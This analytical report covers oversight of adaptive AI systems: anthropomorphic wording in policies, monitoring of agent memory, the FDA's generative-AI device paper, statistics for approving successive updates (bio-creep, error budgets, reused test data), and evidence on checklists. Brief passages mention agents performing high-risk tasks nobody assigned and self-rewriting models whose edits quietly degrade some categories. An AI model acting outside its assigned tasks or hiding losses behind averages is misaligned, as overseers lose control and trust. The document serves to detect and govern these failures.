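One six-question check is designed for policies, contracts, incident reports and other documents about agents. A "yes" to any question means the document may be treating the agent as a person.

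| Question about the document | What to write instead |
|---|---|
| Does it describe the agent as learning from experience, remembering, developing or having a track record? | Name the retrieved text, the configuration or the retraining |
| Does it explain behaviour by the agent's attention, intentions, concern or values? | Describe the outputs and the conditions that produce them |
| Does it treat a more capable model as more mature or trustworthy? | Claim reliability only for the conditions tested |
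| Does it expect the agent to hesitate, push back or use its own judgement? | Set the limits of each task outside the agent |
| Does it give the agent more freedom because it has behaved consistently? | Limit permission to the conditions already demonstrated |
| Does it hold the agent responsible, or fail to name a person who answers for each output? | Name that person |

The fifth question would flag Utah's prescribing pilot, in which physicians check less as the number of cases grows.

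Lasser-Chere and colleagues applied the check to the AI Act and objected, among other things, to the Act's phrase for systems that "continue to learn" after release. That objection is weak for systems that retrain themselves in use, because their weights do change. The paper is conceptual, and nobody has yet compared organisations that use the check with those that don't. Two of the paper's three authors work for the software company Redpanda.

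The memory experiments partly support the argument. All the agents in the office and coding tests changed through stored text, which the researchers could freeze and replay. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that examined retrieved text before the agent answered. It caught 97–98% of the failures in their two simulated offices. Judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings in the medical office and about 60% in the university office were false, so it would be better suited to triggering extra checks than automatic blocks.

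But a record of a change doesn't show what the change will do. A reviewer could read the note about the refund and its high rating without guessing that the agent would make a habit of giving refunds. Few people could read 4,000 stored interactions, and summaries may lose the details needed to check them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's current memory with a reference record of the facts, which would help a reviewer notice when repeated summarizing has altered those facts. Versioning gives agents a baseline and makes their changes reversible, but reviewers still have to discover the effects by testing.

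### The FDA's questions about generative AI

A device that answers free-form questions from patients raises the same difficulty, because nobody can list every question in advance. On 18 August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, inviting views on how to assess such devices before and after sale. The paper is not guidance and does not propose a change of policy.

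The FDA would sort each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Evidence requirements would rise with both. The FDA also describes a "competency-based" approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors, whom nobody tests on every possible case. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten abilities that a manufacturer might test, including these:

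- recognising an emergency without falsely reassuring the patient
- staying within the device's scope when a user tries to push it outside
- calculating doses and converting units
- giving consistent answers when the same question has different wording
- for agents, stopping for human approval before an irreversible action

The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, such as old patient records or a prospective trial. After a change, it could retest the device for the same abilities. This gives an open-ended device a baseline without requiring anyone to list its future changes. The FDA would also apply the tests to the finished device as people use it, including its prompts and safeguards, and not just to the underlying model. Like an advance plan, the tests could miss an unexpected harm.

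The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It also asks how to handle changes that the developer of the underlying model makes, since the device's manufacturer may not control them. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and manufacturers would stay responsible for showing that their devices are safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

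Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from a device's design requirements, but that the FDA doesn't discuss in the paper how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Lenz also notes that the agency has previously offered to accept monitoring in place of some earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

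The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals. Several camps have formed:

- **Provider groups** want technology companies to answer for a device's safety and performance, because its makers are best equipped to evaluate it, as Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports.
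- **Business groups** worry about delay and lost investment. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the federation supports sorting devices by independence and consequences but wants the method refined.
- **Supporters of lighter review before sale** would rely more on monitoring. Innolitics, which announced that it would file a comment, argues that a study before sale measures one frozen version, while monitoring catches failures that no one could predict. It sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of these devices.

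The provider groups are right that a hospital can't evaluate a model it can't inspect. But a manufacturer can't see how its device affects other systems in the hospital, or what later happens to every patient, so it can't do all the monitoring. Lighter early review is riskiest for rare but fatal errors, because the first evidence from monitoring might be a death.

These positions have had little testing in practice. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics points to a narrow, supervised language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the comments would inform future guidance.

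### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could directly measure how well reviewers foresee the effects of updates. They would give experienced reviewers a full description of each real update, including any change to prompts, tools and memory, and ask them to write down which behaviours might get worse. A separate team would then test the new version as broadly as possible and monitor it in use. If the reviewers missed no serious effects in 60 randomly chosen updates, the researchers could be 95% confident that reviewers miss serious effects in fewer than 5% of similar updates. That would be a good argument for advance plans. If they missed serious effects in a third of the updates, such plans would need much stronger monitoring.

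The updates should include some from agents with months of ordinary use, because current studies rely on simulated memories and often on requests chosen to cause trouble. For linked systems, hospitals could replay past updates through the whole chain and count how often a change that passed its own tests made another system perform worse.

Companies could also sample their agents' logs for high-risk tasks that nobody assigned. If such tasks are rare and easy to block, a written list of permitted tasks may be a good enough baseline. If they are common, the Commission will need to decide who becomes the provider when the purpose came from the agent's own actions. It could do so in the guidelines it is preparing on responsibilities between suppliers and their customers.

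## Can many small approved changes add up to a harmful one?

A system can become much worse even if reviewers judge every update correctly. Most tests of an update allow a small loss, up to the non-inferiority margin, because no sample is large enough to prove that two versions perform exactly equally. If the margin is *d* and each version is compared only with the one before it, *k* approved updates can lower performance by up to *kd*. With a margin of 2 percentage points, twelve monthly updates could reduce the share of cases a sepsis alarm detects from 80% to 56%. Four losses as large as Fibresolve's margin would eliminate nearly all of its sensitivity.

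A second problem is that the risk of at least one wrong approval grows with each test, as the risk of a false alarm does with monthly monitoring. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, the chance that twelve independent tests of such versions will pass at least one is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

Both figures describe bad cases. The first assumes that every update loses the full margin on the same measure and that nobody compares the latest version with the first. The second assumes that all twelve versions are unacceptable. If only one version in 20 is unacceptable, the probability of a wrong pass falls to about 3%. Whether the tests are independent matters less, because the chance of a wrong pass across twelve tests, each with a 5% error rate, can't exceed 60%.

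The two problems also combine. A version that is worse by the full margin rarely passes, but one with a smaller loss often does. A test that passes an equally good version 80% of the time will pass one that is half a margin worse about 34% of the time. If a developer proposed twelve versions, each half a margin worse than the one in use, about four would pass on average, and the system would end up about two margins worse than it started.

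### Eight updates judged against three comparators

A moving comparator is the version now in use, and a fixed comparator is the baseline. A third option is the best performance that any approved version has reached.

The table applies all three to a made-up sepsis alarm with a margin of 2 points. It assumes that measurements are exact and that an update has the same effect whichever version it modifies. A vendor might propose an update that detects fewer cases if it also raises fewer false alarms or needs fewer blood tests.

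| Update | Effect on detection (points) | Moving comparator | Fixed comparator | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 77.0% | Rejected; stays at 78.5% | Rejected; stays at 78.5% |
| 3 | +4.0 | 81.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 4 | −1.5 | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 78.0% | 79.5% | Rejected; stays at 81.0% |
| 6 | −1.0 | 77.0% | 78.5% | Rejected; stays at 81.0% |
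| 7 | −1.5 | 75.5% | Rejected; stays at 78.5% | Rejected; stays at 81.0% |
| 8 | −1.5 | 74.0% | Rejected; stays at 78.5% | Rejected; stays at 81.0% |

Under the moving comparator, every update passes, and the alarm's detection rate ends six points below where it started. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would miss about 14 more a year. The fixed comparator, which AEGIS also uses for sensitivity, keeps detection above 78% but allows the alarm to lose all four points gained in update 3. The best-so-far comparator preserves most of that gain but rejects five of the eight updates. One of these, update 6, lowers detection by only one point, and the hospital might have wanted it if it halved the false alarms.

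Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, proved that this pattern is general. With a fixed comparator, the most any measured category can fall below its starting level is the margin plus twice the largest measurement error, however many updates pass. If the margin is 2 points and the largest error is 1 point, the limit is 4 points. With a best-so-far comparator, the same limit applies to the fall from the best level reached. A moving comparator limits only the loss from each update.

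### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

In drug trials, if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, the drugs in use can gradually become less effective. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for AI devices. Under their main rule, an update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

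They compared six policies. One approved every update, and another always kept the original. Two tested each update at the 5% significance level, one against the version in use and the other against the original. The last two required an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and limited errors across updates. One of these, called BAC, limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. The other, BABR, allowed more errors after a version had proved better than an earlier benchmark.

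The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, the developer retrained the model on a growing dataset, so most updates were real improvements.

| Policy | Steady decline: final version | Ups and downs: final version | Real improvement: average over the run |
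|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Neither simple comparator was safe in both of the first two simulations. With the moving comparator, performance fell by about 7 points during the steady decline. The fixed comparator did badly in the second simulation because the original version was poor, so almost any later version could pass, even one much worse than the version it replaced.

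BAC and BABR avoided both failures, but improvement was slower. In the third simulation, about three versions went into use under BAC, counting the original, compared with 39 when every update was approved. BAC's average sensitivity was about 10 points lower than with no checks and about 2 points lower than with the simple comparators. All the policies that allowed updates finished at 95–96%, so the drawback was delay. The developers were simulated, so the results show how each policy can fail, not how often real devices decline.

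### Losses that an average hides

Comparing each change with a fixed baseline is little help if the comparison covers only an average score. Hamm and Zhang had a small language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions for six kinds of mathematics problem. Under two rules that checked only the average score, the score on at least one kind of problem fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. One edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the geometry score from 29% to 8%.

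By the final version, none of the 13 runs still had such a loss. An auditor who examined only that version would have missed all of these losses, even though people would have used the faulty versions in between.

No category fell that far in 30 runs that used a fixed or best-so-far comparator for each category, or in 15 runs that used a moving comparator. But the runs with a moving comparator approved only about four edits each, too few for losses to build up. In longer simulations where improving one category often harmed another, a category fell that far in 20–58% of runs with the moving comparator and in under 1% of runs with the other two.

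A review form should therefore apply the margin to each patient group or task separately. Even then, some losses don't change any score. For example, if a system has two safeguards against the same failure, removing one may leave every test result unchanged, and a later update may remove the other. The form should also include a running list of the safeguards that updates have removed.

### Reusing the same test cases

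Few hospitals have enough cases to test every update on new ones. Suppose two versions of the sepsis alarm disagree on 5% of sepsis cases. With a margin of 2 points, the hospital would need about 770 cases to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. At 20 cases a month, collecting them would take more than three years.

Developers therefore reuse test sets, which can make the nominal error rate meaningless. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and built on whatever passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. With an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above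 negative ones, had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

They propose telling the developer only "approved" or "not approved", and making the test stricter to allow for what those answers still reveal. Fifteen tests can produce 32,767 different comparisons, depending on which earlier updates passed. Dividing the permitted error equally among these comparisons is safe but stricter than necessary. In a simulation of mostly good updates, that method approved two on average, while better methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The most successful method requires the developer to specify in advance how it will retrain the model, much as a change control plan does.

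*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test cases. One method kept the highest-scoring version in each round, and 75 of the about 390 changes it approved brought no improvement on separate data. Another method, which returned only decisions and allowed for every possible history, approved no such changes. Both methods improved accuracy by about 7.0 points, so the false approvals did no lasting harm here. They would matter more in a hospital, where every version is used on patients.

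Repeated testing can also happen within a single update. Staff may watch the results arrive and stop as soon as they look good, which raises the risk of passing an unacceptable update. An "anytime-valid" test allows for this. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) compares such a test to a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new case against the hypothesis that the update is unacceptable. To limit the risk of error to 5%, staff pass the update only if the stake reaches 20, and they can stop testing at any time.

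### Spending one error budget across updates

An error budget limits the total chance of a wrong approval. With a 5% limit across twelve updates, each test could have an error rate of about 0.42%. The sepsis hospital would then need about 1,500 cases per test instead of 770.

If nobody knows how many updates will come, later tests can receive ever smaller shares of the budget. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, make the share for update *r* proportional to 1/*r*². The first update gets about 61% of the budget for updates and the twelfth about 0.4%, and the total never exceeds the limit. They tested this on two AI data analysts, one for drug studies and one for product launches, with a fixed limit of 5% on false positives. False-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation but stayed at or below 4.5% with it, and the analysts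 kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. New test data were easy to produce because a computer simulated them, but something like a job interview is much harder to simulate.

A strict limit on total risk can also stop progress. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires the evidence for each update to fit a risk limit for the whole run. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested two forms of that method, each on 900 proposed updates (*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*). One form approved none and the other approved three.

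Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of approved updates that are unacceptably worse. About 46% of the updates approved by a rule that accepted any higher score were no improvement, compared with 3% under their method. Their method approved only about 14% of the real improvements, compared with about half under the simple rule. Their method still had a slightly higher average gain, at 24.8 points against 23.6. A high rejection rate may therefore limit progress only slightly if the developer can keep proposing changes.

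But their method compares each update with the version in use and tolerates a loss of up to 10 points. In principle, several tolerated losses could add up, although the average largest fall in these runs was only 0.05 points. The sequential method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) has the same gap. It limits the chance of any false verdict across an unlimited series of updates, and people label only the cases on which the two versions disagree, so the typical audit needed 327 labels instead of 2,906. But twelve updates in a row could each be correctly judged "no more than 1 point worse" while the system loses 12 points in total.

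A cap on how often a new version disagrees with the baseline addresses the risk that small changes add up. If each version disagrees with the one before it on 2% of cases, the twelfth update could disagree with the baseline on up to 24%. Improvements also cause disagreements, so exceeding the cap should trigger a full review rather than automatic rejection.

### When a fixed comparator misleads

An old score is a poor basis for comparison once the patient population changes. Suppose the baseline alarm detected 80% of cases three years ago and a new version detects 77% today. The new version seems worse, but if today's patients are harder to diagnose, the baseline might now detect only 72%, which would make the new version better. If today's patients are easier to diagnose, a worse version could seem like an improvement. The hospital should therefore run both versions on the same recent cases.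 This is impossible if the supplier has retired the baseline model, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available for testing.

Even a fair comparison can set too low a standard. If a new treatment makes early detection more valuable, or a rival alarm now detects 90% of cases, matching an 80% baseline is no longer a good reason to keep using the system. A new definition of sepsis could also make some answers in the test set wrong.

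Error budgets also depend on stable conditions. In one of the bio-creep simulations by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of the versions kept changing over time. BAC then approved updates that left sensitivity at 63% in the final round, compared with 77% if the original had been kept. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that such methods control errors only if the data keep the same distribution throughout. Balachandran found that an error rate meant to be 5% rose to 6.4% under gradual drift and 15.9% under sudden shifts. Restarting the calculation on recent data lowered the rate under sudden shifts to about 6.5%.

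The organisation will therefore have to replace the baseline eventually. If it does so every year and allows a loss of 2 points each time, the baseline can still fall, only more slowly. Each new baseline should have to meet a fixed minimum, and the reviewer should give a reason for any loss since the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

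### What to put on the review form

Each remedy leaves a different gap, so a form for frequent updates needs at least one item for each.

| Remedy | What it limits | What it leaves open | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparator | Total loss since the baseline | Loss of later gains; an outdated baseline | Results for the new version, the version in use and the baseline on the same recent cases, by group |
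| Error budget | Wrong approvals across all updates | Accumulation of tolerated losses | A log of every test, including failures, with the budget spent and remaining |
| Fresh test data | Tuning to familiar cases | Samples too small to reveal a loss | When staff collected the cases, how often they have used them and what developers learned from the results |
| Cap on total change | Unnoticed distance from the baseline | Harm concentrated in a small group | The share of cases on which the new version and the baseline disagree, overall and by group |
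| Dated full re-review | Reliance on old conditions and standards | Decline between reviews | The expiry date, and the reason for keeping or replacing the baseline |

An organisation with few test cases can also release fewer updates. If it combined twelve monthly changes into four quarterly ones, the largest tolerated loss under a moving comparator would fall from 12*d* to 4*d*, and the chance of a wrong approval from 46% to about 19%. Each test could also use three times as many new cases. Urgent repairs shouldn't wait for the next quarter. A large improvement in one part of a bundle can hide a loss in another, so the developer should test the parts separately before combining them.

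## Do checklists change what people do?

A review form can include all the right comparisons and still have no effect if staff fill it in without checking anything. Supporters of checklists point to operating theatres, where a one-page list seems to have saved lives. Critics reply that people soon learn to tick the boxes without doing the checks, and that managers then trust the completed forms although nobody works differently. The best evidence for both views comes from surgery.

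### Three studies of surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team pauses to confirm them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of sponges. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded results in selected operating rooms before and after introducing the checklist, which took between a week and a month. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management, and the main investigators visited every site.

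From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used routine health records to compare three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals.

Neither study had a control group, so other changes over the same months could have affected the results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues addressed this problem in a Norwegian trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). They introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two hospitals in random order, one specialty every three to four weeks, and compared specialties already using it with those that had not yet started. This design is called a stepped-wedge trial.

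| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |

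The second Norwegian figure covers only operations where staff used all three parts of the checklist. Staff may skip a checklist when a case is urgent or going badly, so leaving those cases out can make the checklist look more effective than it was. When all operations after adoption are included, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, which is still a large drop. But the study covered only five specialties, so one unusual department could have strongly affected the result.

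### Why Ontario saw so little change

The Ontario result is consistent with a modest benefit from checklists. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes the near-halving at the eight hospitals. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations. For complications, the largest fall within the interval is 10%.

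Ontario's patients also had less to gain. A fifth had eye surgery, and about 61% went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. This can't fully explain the result, because deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients or emergency patients either.

Another possibility is that staff in Ontario often didn't use the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such self-reported figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The province required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or something similar.

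Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist and did not fall among the rest. Much of that difference probably comes from which patients got a complete checklist rather than from the checklist itself.

Another possible explanation is that the earlier studies exaggerated the benefit. People may work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them, and hospitals with disappointing results are less likely to publish them. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the operating room made no difference to the fall in complications, but teams without one may still have known about the study.

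Results from two of the eight hospitals suggest how a checklist might work. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused that fall, it did so through something other than the six steps, perhaps the new team briefings. At another hospital, no patient received all six steps in either period, but the share given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The improvement in antibiotic use may explain most of that drop in infections.

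Later reviews mostly favour checklists, but the evidence is not conclusive. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three found about a quarter fewer deaths with checklists, but they relied mostly on observational studies, and González Mariño rated confidence in them "critically low". *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, another review, includes a study of all Scottish acute hospitals, where deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the checklist.

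### What the records left out

The critics' best evidence is *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025), which compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed they had completed 47%.

The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some others silently. But the records show that staff ticked the same 12 of the 15 items for the first pause in 31 of the 45 operations, which is suspicious. The second pause had eight items and typically lasted about 42 seconds. The records also didn't show when staff had completed each item, so a manager could not have distinguished a check made before the first cut from a box ticked afterwards.

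The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. The Norwegian trial is good evidence that checklists sometimes improve results when teams use them. But a completed checklist doesn't reliably show that the team used it, since the Copenhagen operating room would have scored nearly full marks in an audit that counted completed forms.

### What AI practitioners wanted from a checklist

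AI checklists have been tested much less. The best-known study is Madaio, Stark and colleagues' *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies in 14 interviews and then two rounds of workshops, where participants marked which draft items would be easy or hard to carry out.

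Most fairness work at these companies depended on individuals who cared about it. One engineer described a team with no process, where colleagues occasionally noticed a problem and discussed it. People who raised concerns risked a reputation for slowing everyone down. Participants hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns part of the job, and several compared it to the "big red button" that lets software security staff stop a release.

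They also described what a checklist would need in order to work:

- It should fit moments when the team already pauses, such as a design review.
- Teams should be able to adapt it to their product.
- It should come with examples and guidance on how to do what it asks.
- Senior managers should treat fairness as a priority and reward work on it.

Participants expected trouble with the checklist item on monitoring fairness after launch, which matters a great deal for adaptive systems. Their teams usually tracked speed, revenue and user numbers then, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it before launch.

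The study collected opinions and produced a checklist, but did not test whether teams using the checklist found more problems, changed more decisions or built fairer systems. A follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examines how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work, because general-purpose forms can be too vague to use.

More recent work has not filled the gap. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) uses a checklist in training to help people who don't know where to begin, and warns them not to mistake a completed list for compliance. Dataversity's *Your AI Governance Isn’t Broken, Your Checklist Is*, a practitioner's account of a checklist piloted on two systems, gives two examples of problems found before deployment. In one, alerts meant for human reviewers were going to a shared inbox that nobody watched. In the other, customer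 conversations sent to a supposedly low-risk tool turned out to contain health and financial details. These were real problems, but the pilot had no comparison group, and another kind of review might have found them too.

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no randomised experiments on how AI ethics checklists affect practitioners' behaviour. This was a single search and did not cover impact assessments, model documentation, or forms with copied or machine-drafted answers, so relevant studies of those may exist. For now, the case for AI review forms rests mainly on evidence from surgery, interviews and anecdotes like the unwatched inbox.

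Surgery is also an imperfect guide. Most items on a surgical checklist have a known right answer that the team can check in seconds, but checking whether a retrained model treats older patients fairly may take a week of testing and discussion of what "fairly" means. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer match, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed risks that nobody could list in advance. However, researchers have rarely studied whether those checklists work.

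### How a form fails

Many forms fail because of how they word their questions. If a form asks "Have you assessed bias?", a team that ran one test for bias by sex and a team that tested every group the product affects can both truthfully answer yes.

Even a precise question does little good if the form accepts an answer without evidence. In Copenhagen, ticking an item took the same effort whether or not anyone had checked it. If a form requires a link to the test results, a false answer takes more work, and a reviewer can catch it.

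A form may also collect good answers without giving anyone the power to act on them, as happened when testers doubted the GPT-4o update. The form Dataversity describes separates "blockers", which stop a system from going ahead, from "conditions", which a senior owner can accept temporarily if there is a plan to fix them. Without that distinction, staff may treat every item as negotiable.

A form can also be useless because people fill it in too late. *City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012) reports a criticism that some questions on the surgical checklist come too late for anyone to correct the problem. The same thing happens when a product team fills in its risk assessment the night before a launch that the company has already announced. The person answering then knows that an honest answer to a hard question would disrupt the launch.

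A long, specific answer used to suggest that somebody had spent time on the question, but a language model can now write one in seconds from last year's form and a product description, whether or not anyone has tested the system. Reviewers should therefore give no credit for good prose. They can instead open the linked results, or ask the person who signed to explain the answer without notes. Models can also help reviewers by comparing each answer with the test logs and flagging any that don't match.

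### The copied answer

Copying old answers forward is the most dangerous of these habits for an adaptive system, because the answer may once have been true. It can come with real evidence, a precise figure and a signature, all from an earlier version of the system. That makes it harder for a careful reviewer to notice than a vague or invented answer, which is weak from the start.

The errors also build up quickly. Suppose a sepsis alarm has a form with 40 answers, and each monthly update has a 3% chance of making any given answer false. If the changes are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one answer is wrong after the first update. After a year of copying the old answers, about 12 of the 40 would be wrong. Copying does far less harm when the system is locked, although drift can still make old answers false.

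The Copenhagen videos show the same problem in human teams. Staff came and went during operations because of breaks and shift changes, but nobody repeated any part of the checklist when a new person joined. The record still showed that the team had introduced itself, although some members had joined after the introductions.

It is better to decide in advance what would make each answer on a form out of date, and have the software clear that answer when this happens. Starting every form from blank would waste time and encourage careless answers.

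| Answer on the sepsis alarm's form | Clear it when |
|---|---|
| Detection rate for each age group | The model, the alarm threshold or the mix of patients changes, or six months pass |
| Who responds to an alert, and how quickly | The ward changes its staffing or where alerts go |
| Which patient records the alarm reads | Someone adds or alters a data source |
| How to return to the previous version | The supplier retires that version or changes the data format |
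| Which patients the alarm is for | Another ward starts to use it |

A team may still reuse an answer by naming the version originally tested and explaining why the result still applies. Reviewers can concentrate on answers repeated word for word from the last review. Some will still be correct, such as a hospital's emergency contact, but reviewers should ask about a detection rate that is exactly the same after retraining.

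### Rules for writing items

The findings so far suggest some rules. Some of the evidence for them comes from measurements in operating rooms, and some only from what practitioners said.

| Rule | Finding behind it | Example for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a fact about this product | General-purpose forms can be too vague to use (Madaio and colleagues) | "What share of cases in patients over 75 did this version detect?" |
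| Require evidence that a reviewer can open | Records showed 89% of items done, and video 47% (Møller and colleagues) | A link to the test results, with the version and date |
| Ask while the answer can still change the decision | Some surgical questions came too late to correct a problem (*City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist*) | The form locks before the release meeting |
| Mark the items that stop a release | Teams need to know which requirements are not negotiable (Dataversity) | No release unless a named nurse receives the alerts |
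| Discuss the hardest items aloud | Complications fell at a hospital where the measured steps had not changed (Haynes and colleagues) | A ten-minute meeting on how this update could cause harm |
| Audit a sample of completed forms | Ontario hospitals reported near-perfect use, with no clear benefit (Urbach and colleagues) | A reviewer reruns one test from every tenth form |

Another rule is to name the person who must answer each item. Mehr Jain and colleagues made members of surgical teams responsible for particular items and gave them a memory aid. The share of items completed rose from 27% in 45 operations to 77% in 59 later ones. The teams also received training and a revised checklist, so naming people accounts for only part of the increase. But it takes little effort, and people can no longer excuse a missed item by saying they thought someone else had checked it.

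Forms should also be short. Madaio and colleagues describe how airline pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks, and so missed critical actions. When an organisation adds a question after an incident, it should look for one to remove. People can also lose patience near the end of a checklist. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time but completed less than half of its final part. Questions about monitoring and rollback usually come last on an AI form, but for an adaptive system they should come earlier.

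Numerical pass marks are harder to judge. Some practitioners in the 2020 study feared that teams would game any fixed threshold, and the researchers left thresholds out of their checklist. But without a threshold, a team can look at its results and then decide they are good enough. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the product team to set the pass mark and keep the test cases, while the team explains anything the number might not capture.

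### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could test AI review forms much as the Norwegian team tested the surgical checklist, by randomising who uses them. Suppose several companies contribute product teams that update their systems at least once a month. The researchers would assign each team at random to one of three groups:

- The first group carries on with its usual release process.
- The second adds a checklist of yes-or-no questions.
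- The third adds a template with the same topics, but one that requires evidence, names who answers and lets a reviewer block the release.

The second and third groups would get the same amount of training and attention. If both did better than the first group by the same amount, the cause would probably be the pause or the extra attention, and the less demanding checklist would be enough. If only the third group did better, the evidence and the power to block would be worth the extra effort. If neither did better, the critics would have a strong case.

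The researchers would secretly plant faults in proposed updates. The main outcome would have to be the number of faults each group stopped, not the number of forms it completed. If a group missed a planted fault, a coordinator would remove it before the update reached users. An outside team would also run the same tests on every released version and record any serious defects. The researchers should also count delays and good updates wrongly blocked, because a group could stop every fault by releasing nothing.

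If teams normally stop half of the planted faults and the template would raise that to 65%, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes six faults per team and makes some allowance for faults within a team having similar outcomes. The total of 126 teams is more than most companies could supply alone, but feasible for an industry body or a regulator.

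A stepped-wedge trial would need fewer teams and would suit a company that plans to give everyone the form anyway. But AI tools improve so quickly that teams might catch more faults later in the year even without the form, so comparing separate groups over the same months would make the result easier to interpret.

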